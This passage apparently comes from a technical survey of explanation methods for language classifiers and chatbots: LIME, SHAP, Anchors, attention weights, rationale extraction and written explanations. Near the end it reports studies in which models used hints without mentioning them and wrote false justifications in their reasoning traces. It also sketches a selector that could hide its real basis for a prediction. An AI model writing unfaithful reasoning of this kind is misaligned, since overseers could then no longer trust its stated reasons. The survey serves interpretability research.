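"Good" scores −0.16. The surrogate predicts 0.15 for the full sentence, close to the true 0.10, but it predicts 0.97 for the text with neither word, where the classifier returns 0.50. The error can be this large because that text has a low weight. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the model is highly non-linear even near the input. They suggest measuring the error on the altered texts and showing it to the user.

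One newsgroup classifier in the LIME paper separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of new posts, but LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts were in the atheism class.

With 5,000 altered texts, LIME explained a prediction by a random forest, an older type of classifier, in under three seconds on a laptop. An explanation for a large image network took about ten minutes. Users can choose the number of runs, but fewer runs make the scores less reliable. A text with 30 different words has about a billion possible altered versions, so 5,000 is a tiny sample, and another sample can produce different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues say the weights make LIME fairly robust to this noise. The weights reduce the influence of texts that differ more from the original,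 but the sample is still random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty from sampling.

Two other design choices affect what a LIME score means. First, LIME removes every occurrence of a word together, so it cannot distinguish a "not" in the first sentence from a "not" in the last, as *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) points out. Second, LIME fits a straight line to probabilities, although a line can go below 0 or above 1. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two remedies, each of which makes the scores harder to read. Fitting the logits instead gives scores in units further removed from the decision. If the surrogate's output is squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, the scores no longer add up to that output.

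### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's payoff among the players. For text, the players are the words and the payoff is the model's output. The calculation starts with an empty text, adds the words one at a time in some order, and credits each word with the resulting change in output. A word's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

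The example has two orders:

- If "good" comes first, it raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.90 and gets +0.40. "Not" then lowers it to 0.10 and gets −0.80.
- If "not" comes first, it lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.40 and gets −0.10. "Good" then lowers it to 0.10 and gets −0.30.

The averages are +0.05 for "good" and −0.45 for "not". They add up to −0.40, the difference between the scores of the full sentence and the text with neither word. Shapley values have this property, called completeness.

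Many orders share the same set of earlier words, so the usual formula groups them. With $N$ for the set of all $d$ words and $v(S)$ for the output when only the words in $S$ are present,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big] .$$

The fraction is the share of word orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$. An exact calculation needs the output for every subset, which takes $2^d$ runs for $d$ words. That is 32 runs for five words and about a million for 20. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 words.

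One way to approximate the values is to average over a random sample of orders. The variance of this estimate falls in proportion to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found a route that needs fewer runs for similar accuracy. Their framework is called SHAP, and this version of it is KernelSHAP. It uses the same kind of regression as LIME but replaces the weights with

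$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)} ,$$

where $|z|$ is the number of words present. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the regression returns exactly the Shapley values if it includes every subset. In practice it uses a sample.

The weights are symmetric in the number of words present and missing. For a five-word text, each version with one or four words present gets a weight of 0.2, and each version with two or three gets 0.067. LIME, by contrast, gives little weight to texts with most of their words missing. The formula gives infinite weight to the full text and the empty text, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on both. In the example, the surrogate becomes $0.50 + 0.05\,z_{\text{good}} - 0.45\,z_{\text{not}}$. It is exact for the full sentence and for the text with neither word, but it is off by 0.35 for each text with only one of the two words.

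### Why the scores for "good" have different signs

| Method | "good" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −0.30 | −0.80 | −1.10 |
| LIME-style fit | −0.16 | −0.66 | −0.82 |
| Shapley values | +0.05 | −0.45 | −0.40 |

None of these calculations contains a mistake. The classifier's response to "good" depends on whether "not" is there: the word adds 0.40 without "not" and subtracts 0.30 with it. Each method combines these two effects into one number,

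$$s_{\text{good}} = (1-t)\,(-0.30) + t\,(+0.40) ,$$

and they differ only in $t$, the share given to the text without "not". Leave-one-out uses $t = 0$ because it looks only at the actual sentence. Shapley values use $t = 0.5$ because "good" comes before "not" in half of the orders. With the weights chosen above, the LIME-style fit works out at $t = 0.2$.

The sign changes at about $t = 0.43$, and in LIME $t$ depends on how fast the weights fall with distance. If all four texts had equal weight, "good" would score +0.05, the same as its Shapley value. A setting that most users never look at can therefore determine whether a word appears to support or oppose a prediction.

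The right method depends on what the user wants to know. Leave-one-out measures what deleting "good" would do to this sentence, while Shapley values divide the whole difference between the full sentence and the text without "not" and "good" between those two words. The Shapley value of +0.05 understates how much "good" matters, since the word had a large effect both with "not" and without it.

A separate score for each pair of words can show both effects. Sarpong and Commey describe one such extension, the Shapley-Taylor interaction index. Applied to pairs, it gives "good" +0.40, "not" −0.10 and the combination −0.70. The three numbers still add up to −0.40, and they describe the classifier's behavior on all four texts exactly. But the number of pairs grows quickly, and a 100-word text has 4,950, too many for anyone to read.

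### Anchors

A LIME explanation doesn't specify which other texts it applies to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of "This movie is not bad", for which LIME assigned "not" a positive score. A user who applied that score to "not good" would predict the wrong verdict. The paper instead proposes a rule called an anchor, which lists words that are enough to keep the model's verdict the same however the rest of the text changes.

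Formally, a set of words $A$ from the text $x$ is an anchor if

$$\Pr\big[f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ contains } A\big] \ge \tau ,$$

where $z$ is a randomly altered version of $x$ and $f$ now stands for the predicted class. The probability on the left is the anchor's precision, and Ribeiro and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95. The whole text is always an anchor but a useless one, so they look for the anchor with the greatest coverage, meaning the one that applies to the largest share of altered texts.

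The search starts with an empty rule and adds one word at a time. For each candidate rule, it runs the model on altered texts that contain the rule's words and counts how often the prediction stays the same. A multi-armed bandit algorithm assigns more runs to candidates that are still hard to tell apart, and the search keeps the ten best for the next round. The number of runs is not fixed in advance, and the explanations in the paper took from a few seconds to a few minutes.

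In the running example, the verdict is negative. If "not" is kept, the probability of "positive" is 0.10 or 0.40, depending on whether "good" is removed. The verdict stays negative in both cases, so "not" alone is an anchor with perfect precision. If "good" is kept and "not" may be removed, the verdict changes half the time.

This result depends on leaving a gap where "good" was. The paper instead describes replacing missing words with similar words of the same part of speech. Some altered texts would then read "The film is not bad", and a good classifier would call them positive. "Not" would no longer be enough, and the anchor would become "not good", the anchor Ribeiro and colleagues report for their own classifier. Lopardo and colleagues found that the official code doesn't follow the paper's procedure. By default, it gives each word outside the anchor a 50% chance of being replaced with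 an unknown-word token.

With that default, an anchor can leave out words that the prediction depends on. Suppose a classifier returns "positive" only if a review contains both "great" and "good", and a review has "great" once and "good" five times. The chance that all five copies of "good" are removed is 1 in 32, so the anchor "great" has a precision of about 0.97. That is above the threshold, so the explanation omits "good". Lopardo and colleagues proved that words can drop out of anchors in this way when they occur too often.

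Anchors also become long and specific when an input is close to the model's decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of an income classifier that assigned a probability of only 57% to its prediction for one person. The anchor listed nine of the person's 12 attributes, so it applied to almost nobody else. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more informative in such cases.

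The methods also differ in speed. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) limited each method to 1,000 passes through BERT per explanation. The paper's supplement reports that explaining 500 long texts on one graphics card took 2.5 minutes with the plain gradient (about 0.3 seconds per text), 2.5 hours with LIME (about 18 seconds per text) and 17 hours with Anchors (about two minutes per text).

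### What to put in a word's place

Every method in this section uses the model's output for a text with words removed, and there are several ways to remove them. The table shows what happens when "good" is removed from the example.

| Way of removing "good" | What the model receives | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The film is not" | The model copes with broken sentences, and with later words moving forward |
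| Mask token | The sentence with a mask token at the end | The model treats the mask as missing information |
| Unknown-word token | The sentence with an unknown word at the end | An unfamiliar word carries no information of its own |
| Zero vector | The sentence with zeros as the last embedding | Zeros mean nothing to the model |
| Attention mask | The full sentence, with attention to "good" switched off | The other tokens work normally around a gap |
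| Resampling | "The film is not bad", "The film is not long" and so on | The replacements are as common as in real text |

All of these except resampling usually create inputs unlike any in the model's training. Hase and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word leaves just the mask token, which the classifier never saw in that training. Its output for the mask therefore depends largely on arbitrary factors, such as the random numbers that training started from. Every word's score is a comparison with that output, so these factors affect every explanation.

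One experiment tested which removal method disturbs a model least by removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measuring the loss of accuracy. It used BERT and its close relative RoBERTa on film reviews and on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The attention mask and the mask token did best. On film reviews, zero vectors lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10 points more than mask tokens did, and deletion lowered RoBERTa's by up to 5 points more than the attention mask did. Both models were trained with mask tokens, but most chatbots were not, so the good result for mask tokens may not carry over to them.

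Resampling was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising because it produces the most natural texts. Some of the gap may come from an uneven comparison. According to the supplement, each of the other methods got a majority vote over ten versions of every text with different tokens missing, while resampling got only one version because it was so slow.

Hase and colleagues' preferred solution is to add a copy of each training text with most of its tokens removed, so that the model learns to handle gaps. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.7 points on average. Accuracy on texts with gaps rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. However, this produces a new model, so it doesn't help explain an existing one.

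Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, take resampling to its limit by averaging over every token in the vocabulary. For a prompt $p$ and a response $r$, the score of the token in position $i$ is

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{P(r \mid p \text{ with position } i \text{ unknown})} .$$

The denominator weights each possible token by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. A model that writes from left to right does not output these weights directly, because they depend on the words after the token as well as those before it, but they can be calculated from the model's next-token probabilities using Bayes' rule. This method needs no mask token and no arbitrary settings. As written, it requires one run per vocabulary token for each position, or a million runs for a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000. Shilpika and colleagues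 tested it on seven short prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards.

Shapley values also require choosing whether the replacements for removed words should depend on the words that remain. Suppose a classifier responds only to "Angeles", and "Los" almost never appears without it. If the replacements have to fit the context, a text that keeps only "Los" will get "Angeles" back nearly every time, so the two words will share the credit equally even though the classifier doesn't use "Los". If the replacements ignore the context, "Angeles" gets all the credit, but the classifier has to process phrases that nobody writes, such as "blue Angeles".

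Sarpong and Commey report that researchers disagree about whether the replacements for removed words should fit the remaining context or ignore it. Janzing and colleagues favor ignoring the context because, they argue, fitting it confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues object that ignoring it tests the model on inputs it will never receive. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with replacements that fit the context, but their practical estimates assume that the features are independent, which amounts to ignoring it. Two sets of SHAP values for the same prediction can therefore differ because their users handled missing words differently.

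### Input reduction

Feng and colleagues studied the words that removal methods rank as unimportant. Their procedure, input reduction, repeatedly removes the least important word and recalculates the scores for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. They also tried several removal orders in parallel to find even shorter reduced inputs. The remaining words should be the ones the prediction depends on.

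The texts left by input reduction were mostly nonsense. In one example, a reading-comprehension model was given a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction cut the question down to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Across three tasks (reading comprehension, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and questions about images), the average length after reduction was between 1.5 and 2.3 words.

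People could not do the same. On the reduced questions, crowd workers' reading comprehension score fell from 81 to 32, and their accuracy on image questions from 76% to 41%. They split almost evenly when asked to choose between the words that remained after reduction and the same number of randomly chosen words.

Feng and colleagues blame the models' overconfidence. Training rewards a model for confident answers to sensible questions and never teaches it to be unsure about senseless ones. In one example, a paragraph said where two football teams practiced, and the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The first word removed was "Broncos". Without it, nobody could tell which team the question meant, yet the model's confidence hardly changed. Leave-one-out would give "Broncos" a low score, which Feng and colleagues consider right because the fault lies in the model.

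The experiment does show, however, that a low score means only that the word makes little difference while the others are present. In another question, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, after one unimportant word was removed. Scores for the full text therefore don't show what will happen when several words are removed.

Feng and colleagues partly corrected the behavior by training the models further to be uncertain about remnants. The average remnant in reading comprehension grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on full questions. Their models had older designs than today's transformers, but Hase and colleagues found something similar in BERT. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT was on average 1.7 percentage points more confident on the best small sets of words that a search found than on the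 full text. After training on texts with gaps, it was 14 points less confident on the best sets than on the full text.

### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual edit explains an output by showing a small change to the text that would have produced a different one. With $d$ for the size of the change and $y'$ for the other output, the aim is to find

$$\arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') = y' .$$

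In the running example, deleting "good" leaves the probability of "positive" at 0.40, so the verdict stays negative. Deleting "not" raises it to 0.90. The counterfactual edit is therefore "The film is good", which explains the verdict by showing that the classifier would have called the review positive without "not". An anchor instead identifies the words that keep the verdict from changing.

Edits can also replace or add words, which makes them better than deletion at exposing some shortcuts. If a classifier labels every review containing "film" as negative, changing "film" to "movie" reverses the prediction, and a developer will see the problem at once. But a text usually has many possible edits, and a single edit doesn't fully explain the decision. The same formula also describes the search for adversarial examples, which are small changes designed to fool a model. An edit should read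 naturally to be useful as an explanation, but the formula doesn't ensure this.

Luo and colleagues left counterfactuals out of their survey because research on them in language processing had barely begun. Shilpika and colleagues later came across a useful edit through their word scores. They gave a small Llama model a prompt that began with the label "Passage" and asked when the Cassini space probe was launched. The model's reply was garbled, and part of the word "Passage" had a negative score, meaning other tokens would have made that reply more likely. The top alternative suggested the word "Sentence", and with that label the model gave a clear answer of 1997.

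### Phrases, sentences and models behind an interface

Prompts for large models can run to thousands of words, and removing the words one by one is slow and produces scores that few people would read. Scoring phrases or sentences instead reduces the number of features and can also remove disagreements between methods. If "not good" counts as one feature in the running example, leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values all give it −0.40, because there is no longer an interaction between features to divide.

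Deciding where to divide the text is difficult. Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) review several automatic approaches in *CafGa*. One by Chen and colleagues splits the text into smaller and smaller groups and scores each one, which works poorly for long texts. MExGen, by Paes and colleagues, starts with large units such as paragraphs and divides only the highest-scoring one further. This avoids many model runs but can miss an important phrase in a lower-scoring paragraph.

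Boyle and colleagues let the user choose how to divide the text. In their example, GPT-4o mini correctly decided not to recommend a restaurant to a customer. When whole sentences were scored, one about the restaurant's menu and one about the customer's tastes scored high. The user then split these sentences and found high scores for the phrases saying that steak tartare was the only dish and that the customer did not eat raw meat. The finer explanation also did better in a deletion test (0.96 against 0.77).

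Their tool runs KernelSHAP on models that return only text. Without access to probabilities, it requests ten responses to each altered prompt and counts how many contain the answer in question. An estimate from ten responses can easily be off by 0.16, which is as large as the LIME-style score for "good", although the regression averages out some of this error. The standard SHAP software uses up to 2,048 altered prompts plus two for each feature, so 100 features could require more than 22,000 responses. For interactive use, the tool takes only as many samples as it can collect in a reasonable time.

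*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* avoids querying the model for each explanation. LIME fits a new surrogate for every input, whereas this method trains one surrogate on many prompts and responses collected in advance. The surrogate learns to give a low number, called an energy, to prompts and responses that belong together, and a high one to mismatched pairs. A second network, the interpreter, then learns to pick out the prompt sentences behind a chosen part of the response. Its training minimizes

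$$E(\text{chosen sentences},\, y) - E(\text{remaining sentences},\, y) + \lambda \cdot (\text{number chosen}) ,$$

where $y$ is the chosen part of the response and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the training favors short explanations. After training, an explanation takes a single pass through the interpreter and no calls to the model.

The saving means there is less evidence about the particular response. Leave-one-out tests how the model responds without a sentence, but the interpreter only estimates which sentences usually go with such a response. If a prompt contains a sentence on the same topic as the answer, the interpreter may select it even though the model would have answered the same way without it. The paper therefore describes its method as observational rather than causal. A user who can make a few more calls to the model could check the result by deleting the selected sentences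 and running it again.

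## Attention weights, extracted passages and written reasons

A model computes attention weights each time it produces an output, unlike the scores from gradients and word removal, which are computed afterwards. Some classifiers select a passage and base their prediction on that passage alone, and chatbots will write out reasons for their answers on request. Because these explanations come from the model itself, people may be inclined to trust them more than scores added afterwards.

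### Attention weights

The dispute over attention concerned classifiers much simpler than today's chatbots. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly tested models built around an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory. This encoder turns each word into a vector $h_t$, which also carries information from the surrounding words. An attention layer compares every vector with a query $Q$, such as a question that the model has to answer, and computes

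$$\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\phi(h, Q)\big), \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha) .$$

The function $\phi$ measures how well each vector matches the query, and the $\alpha_t$ are the attention weights. These weights add up to 1 and are never negative, so they cannot show that a word counted against the output. The last step multiplies the weighted average by learned numbers $\theta$ and turns the result into a probability.

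The formula also shows how very different weights can give the same output. The class score $\theta \cdot h_\alpha$ is a weighted average of one number per word, $\theta \cdot h_t$. Suppose that for "The film is not good" and the negative class, these numbers are 1, 3, 2, 2 and 2. Putting all the weight on "not" gives a class score of 2, or a probability of 0.88, and so does putting it all on "is" or splitting it equally between "The" and "film". An attention weight shows how much of a word's vector enters the average, but not what the vector contains.

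### The case against attention

Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. If different weights produce the same prediction, both sets explain it equally well, and there is no basis for calling the original set the reason.

To test the first premise, Jain and Wallace ranked words by attention, by gradient and by leave-one-out on ten datasets. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. With the LSTM encoder, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. It was 0.37 for long film reviews, so the two rankings agreed on the order of about two thirds of word pairs. With a simple encoder that processed each word separately, the range was 0.48 to 0.84. The gap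 is probably because an LSTM mixes words before attention weighs them, so a high weight on the vector for "good" may reflect "not". Disagreement between methods does not by itself show which one is wrong, and Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients as the truth.

They tested the second premise in two ways, keeping the word vectors fixed in both. First, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output, which was often small even when one word had most of the attention. Next, they searched for "adversarial" weights, as different as possible from the originals, that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 in question answering). For many texts, they found weights that were almost as different from the originals as two sets of weights can be. In one negative film review, the model's attention was concentrated on "waste". The adversarial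 weights moved it to "was", and the probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01.

One exception was the task of recognizing diabetes from hospital records. When the model predicted that a patient had the disease, changing the attention weights changed the output considerably. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few telltale words determined these predictions.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of which words those vectors came from. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the rest of the classifier again. In models that weighed whole sentences, removing the sentence with the most attention usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed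 the predicted class.

Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention until the prediction changed. If attention identifies the items that matter, the prediction should change after few removals. In every model with an encoder, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. This gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each attention weight, so unlike the weight alone, it reflects the contents of the vectors. Ranking by the product of the gradient and the weight often worked slightly better still. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, which again suggests that the encoder's mixing of words is a main cause of the problem.

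### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had bypassed these parameters and picked new weights separately for every text, so they had not shown that any actual model would produce them. An average film review has 179 words, and the new weights had to match only one number, the model's output, so it would be surprising if no alternative existed.

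Their second objection is that attention offers one explanation, which need not be the only one. If either adjective in "a superb and wonderful film" is enough to support the prediction, an explanation that names just one of them can still be correct. Camburu (2020) similarly argues in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* that a prediction often has more than one correct explanation in terms of its input.

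Wiegreffe and Pinter also ran four experiments on six of the classification datasets:

1. They forced the model to give every word the same weight. On two news datasets this barely lowered its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1 (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them). They dropped these datasets from the remaining tests, since weights that a model does not need cannot explain much.
2. They trained the same model eight times from different random starting points. On short film reviews the weights stayed similar, but on diabetes-free records they varied widely anyway, so adversarial weights that differ a lot are less remarkable there.
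3. They gave fixed attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context, and trained it to do the same task. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help.
4. They trained a complete second model to imitate the first model's outputs with attention weights as different as possible. Unlike the earlier adversary, it had to use one set of parameters for all texts.

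The second model matched the original's accuracy with clearly different weights on all four remaining datasets, although it could not move the weights as far as Jain and Wallace had. Wiegreffe and Pinter also used the second model's weights in the third experiment. The table shows the simpler network's F1 scores with each source of weights.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
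|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped more than any others on three datasets and came within 0.001 of the best on the fourth, so they are not arbitrary. The experiment shows that the weights mark words that are useful for the task. However, a person could mark useful words without knowing anything about the model, so this result does not show that the LSTM's own prediction depended on those words.

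The disagreement is partly about the word "explanation". Jain and Wallace mean a faithful account of which inputs were responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that other researchers accept a plausible reconstruction of the decision. On that definition, it is no objection that other attention weights could give the same prediction, and only a study with people could settle whether attention qualifies. The two sides are closer on faithfulness than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that under the stricter definition it is reasonable to ask whether other weights would give the same prediction, and that their own adversary should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the one faithful account.

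### Attention since the dispute

The experiments covered small classifiers, mostly with a single layer of attention. A transformer has many layers with several attention heads each, so a user has to choose which weights to look at. By the later layers, each token's vector contains information from many other tokens, which makes the mixing problem worse.

*Order in the Court* (2021) lists several proposed improvements, such as training models to concentrate their attention on few words, or taking the length of each vector into account, since a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5. It also cites a more basic objection by Bastings and Filippova, who ask why attention needs to be faithful when other methods exist for scoring the input. Whether attention weights help explain a model may also depend on the task. *Attention, please!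 A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) describes findings that the weights were essential for explaining models that compare two texts, although shuffling them made little difference on other tasks.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found attention weights uninformative about why a language model sometimes produced a word it had been told not to use. In the hardest cases, the instruction's mention of the forbidden word received an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. These are averages over heads and layers, so they could conceal a difference in a few heads.

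### Classifiers that select a passage first

One way to avoid the problems of attention is to remove the unselected words altogether. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built a model from two networks. The selector reads the whole text and chooses some of its words, which form the rationale. The predictor receives only those words and produces the output. (Lei and colleagues call the two parts the generator and the encoder.)

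Nobody tells the selector which words are right. Training instead minimizes a cost that rewards accurate predictions from short, connected passages. With $z_t = 1$ for a selected word, $z_t = 0$ for any other word and $y$ for the correct output, the cost is

$$\lVert \mathrm{pred}(z, x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}| .$$

The second term counts the selected words, and the third counts the places where a selected word stands next to an unselected one. Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2 = 2\lambda_1$ in their main experiment. In the running example, selecting "not good" then adds $2\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_1 = 4\lambda_1$ to the cost. Selecting "film" and "good" adds $2\lambda_1 + 6\lambda_1 = 8\lambda_1$, because the two words are not adjacent.

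"Rationalizing Neural Predictions" tested its model on beer reviews in which users rated the appearance, smell and feel of each beer separately. For about 1,000 reviews, people had marked which sentences were about which aspect. Of the words the model selected to predict the appearance rating, 96% were in sentences marked as being about appearance, compared with 81% of the words with the highest attention weights in another model. For smell the figures were 95% and 88%, and for feel 80% and 65%.

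These figures measure plausibility, since they compare the selected passages with those people would choose. They also depend on how Lei and colleagues prepared the data. Ratings of different aspects tend to rise and fall together, so praise for the taste can predict the rating for smell. Lei and colleagues therefore trained on reviews in which the ratings were less correlated. Otherwise, the selector could have chosen a passage that predicted the rating but described a different aspect.

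### The training problem

Training works by small adjustments, but a word is either in the passage or not, so the cost has no gradient with respect to the choice. Trying every selection is also impossible, because a review of 145 words has about $4 \times 10^{43}$ of them. Lei and colleagues let the selector output probabilities $p(z \mid x)$, draw a few passages at random, and use the identity

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{cost}(z)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cost}(z)\, \nabla \log p(z \mid x)\big] .$$

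The selector becomes more likely to choose passages that led to a low loss and less likely to choose those that led to a high loss. The estimate is noisy because it comes from a few draws. The two networks also depend on each other, because the predictor learns only from the passages it receives and the selector learns only from how well the predictor uses them. If the selector starts by choosing poor passages, the predictor may adapt to them.

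Later researchers changed the procedure. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes a version by Bastings and colleagues that draws a continuous number for each word and cuts it off at 0 and 1. Many words are still fully selected or fully excluded, but gradients can pass through the rest, and the model performed better. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes another solution, which is to train the two networks separately. The selector then needs something else to learn from, such as word scores from a model that reads the full text.

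### What a sufficient passage can hide

Jain and Wallace wrote that the inputs a model selects in this way are responsible for its output "by construction". This is true of the predictor, which receives only those inputs. But the selector processes the whole text, and the explanation doesn't describe how it selects the inputs.

In an extreme case, the selector classifies the review itself and signals the result to the predictor through its choice of words. Suppose it keeps only the first word of a review it judges negative and only the last word of one it judges positive. The predictor will be accurate if it can learn to tell typical first words from typical last words. The rationale for "The film is not good" would be "The", which is enough for the prediction but doesn't show the reader why the review is negative. The penalty even favors this code, because a single word at the edge of the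 text adds $3\lambda_1$, less than the $4\lambda_1$ for "not good".

A less extreme case would be much harder to notice. A long review might complain about the plot but praise the acting. If the selector classifies the review as negative overall and passes on only a complaint, the rationale will look convincing, but a reader will not learn that the text contained opposing evidence or why the complaint outweighed it. Training the networks separately doesn't solve this, since the selector still receives the whole text.

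### Reasons in sentences

Extracted passages can only repeat the input, but many reasons require knowledge that the input does not state. Given the sentence "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck", a model should conclude that a man is touching a truck. The reason is that leaning over a truck implies touching it, but the sentence does not say so.

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) contains written reasons for the labels of about 570,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers saw the correct label, highlighted the words that mattered, and wrote an explanation. The researchers checked a sample of 1,000 explanations and counted about 10% as errors.

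One motive was to make shortcuts harder to use. Other researchers had found that a model could label 67% of the pairs correctly from the second sentence alone, because words such as "nobody" mostly occur in contradictions. When Camburu and colleagues trained a model to write explanations from only that sentence, about 7 of the first 100 were correct, whereas a similar model that predicted labels got 66 of the same 100 right.

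They then compared two ways to produce an explanation. In joint generation, a classifier chooses the label, and another part of the same model writes an explanation for it. In explain-then-predict, one network writes the explanation first, and a second network infers the label from the explanation alone. They checked the first 100 explanations by hand. For joint generation, they counted only cases with a correct label.

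| Design | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Joint generation | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explain-then-predict | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explain-then-predict with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

Explaining first lowered accuracy by about two points but gave better explanations. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the researchers chose the joint model's settings for accurate labels and the other two models' settings for good explanations. About two thirds of the joint model's explanations were wrong, but an automatic measure of overlap with human explanations would not have revealed this. The joint model scored 22.4 on that measure, and the human explanations scored 22.5 when compared with one another.

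A correct explanation can still be unfaithful. In joint generation, the classifier chooses the label first, and the text only has to fit it. In explain-then-predict, the label depends only on the explanation, but the first network could still choose a label first and encode it in its phrasing, much as a selector could with a single word. It would learn such phrasing from the human explanations. Workers often wrote "X implies Y" when the first sentence implied the second, and "Just because X, doesn't mean Y" when it neither implied nor contradicted it. A network that saw only the human explanations recovered the right label 97% of the time, and some of that success may have come from these patterns.

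### Explanations that contradict each other

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for contradictions in the best explain-then-predict model. They took one of its explanations and wrote the opposite, for example by deleting "not". Another model, trained to work backwards, proposed a new second sentence that might produce this opposite explanation. They then gave the new pair to the original model and checked what it wrote.

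In one example, the first sentence described a man snowboarding in midair. When the second sentence was "A guy is outside in the snow", the model generated the explanation that snowboarding is done outside and correctly predicted "implies". When the second sentence was "The guy is outside", it generated the explanation that snowboarding is not done outside and wrongly predicted "contradicts". Because this model predicts the label from its explanation, a false explanation usually leads to a wrong label.

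The search found 540 distinct contradictions from 9,824 test pairs. A manual check suggested that about 443 of them came from realistic sentences, a success rate of about 4.5%. The researchers found no contradictions when they looked through outputs by hand, so ordinary users might rarely see one.

A contradiction between two explanations shows that something is wrong with either the explanations or the model's reasoning, so it does not prove that either explanation is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a model that answers questions about a photograph and might detect a dog when processing one question but miss it when processing another. "There is a dog" and "there is no dog" would then both accurately describe how the model reached its answers.

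### Reasoning traces

Large models now often write a long series of steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. This resembles explain-then-predict, except that the question stays in the input, so the answer can depend on it directly and bypass the written steps.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier evidence that reasoning traces can mislead. When researchers added hints to questions, models used the hints without mentioning them, and wrote elaborate false justifications for answers that came from wrong hints. One study found that larger models relied less on their written steps than smaller models did. Another found that traces can become more faithful on harder tasks, where a model may need the steps.

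Wei and colleagues tried to measure how much each step affects later ones. Their method, AttriCoT, splits the prompt and the model's output into units such as sentences. It removes one unit at a time and runs the model over the remaining text, recording how probable each later unit still is. A linear surrogate then describes the results for each output unit $y_t$:

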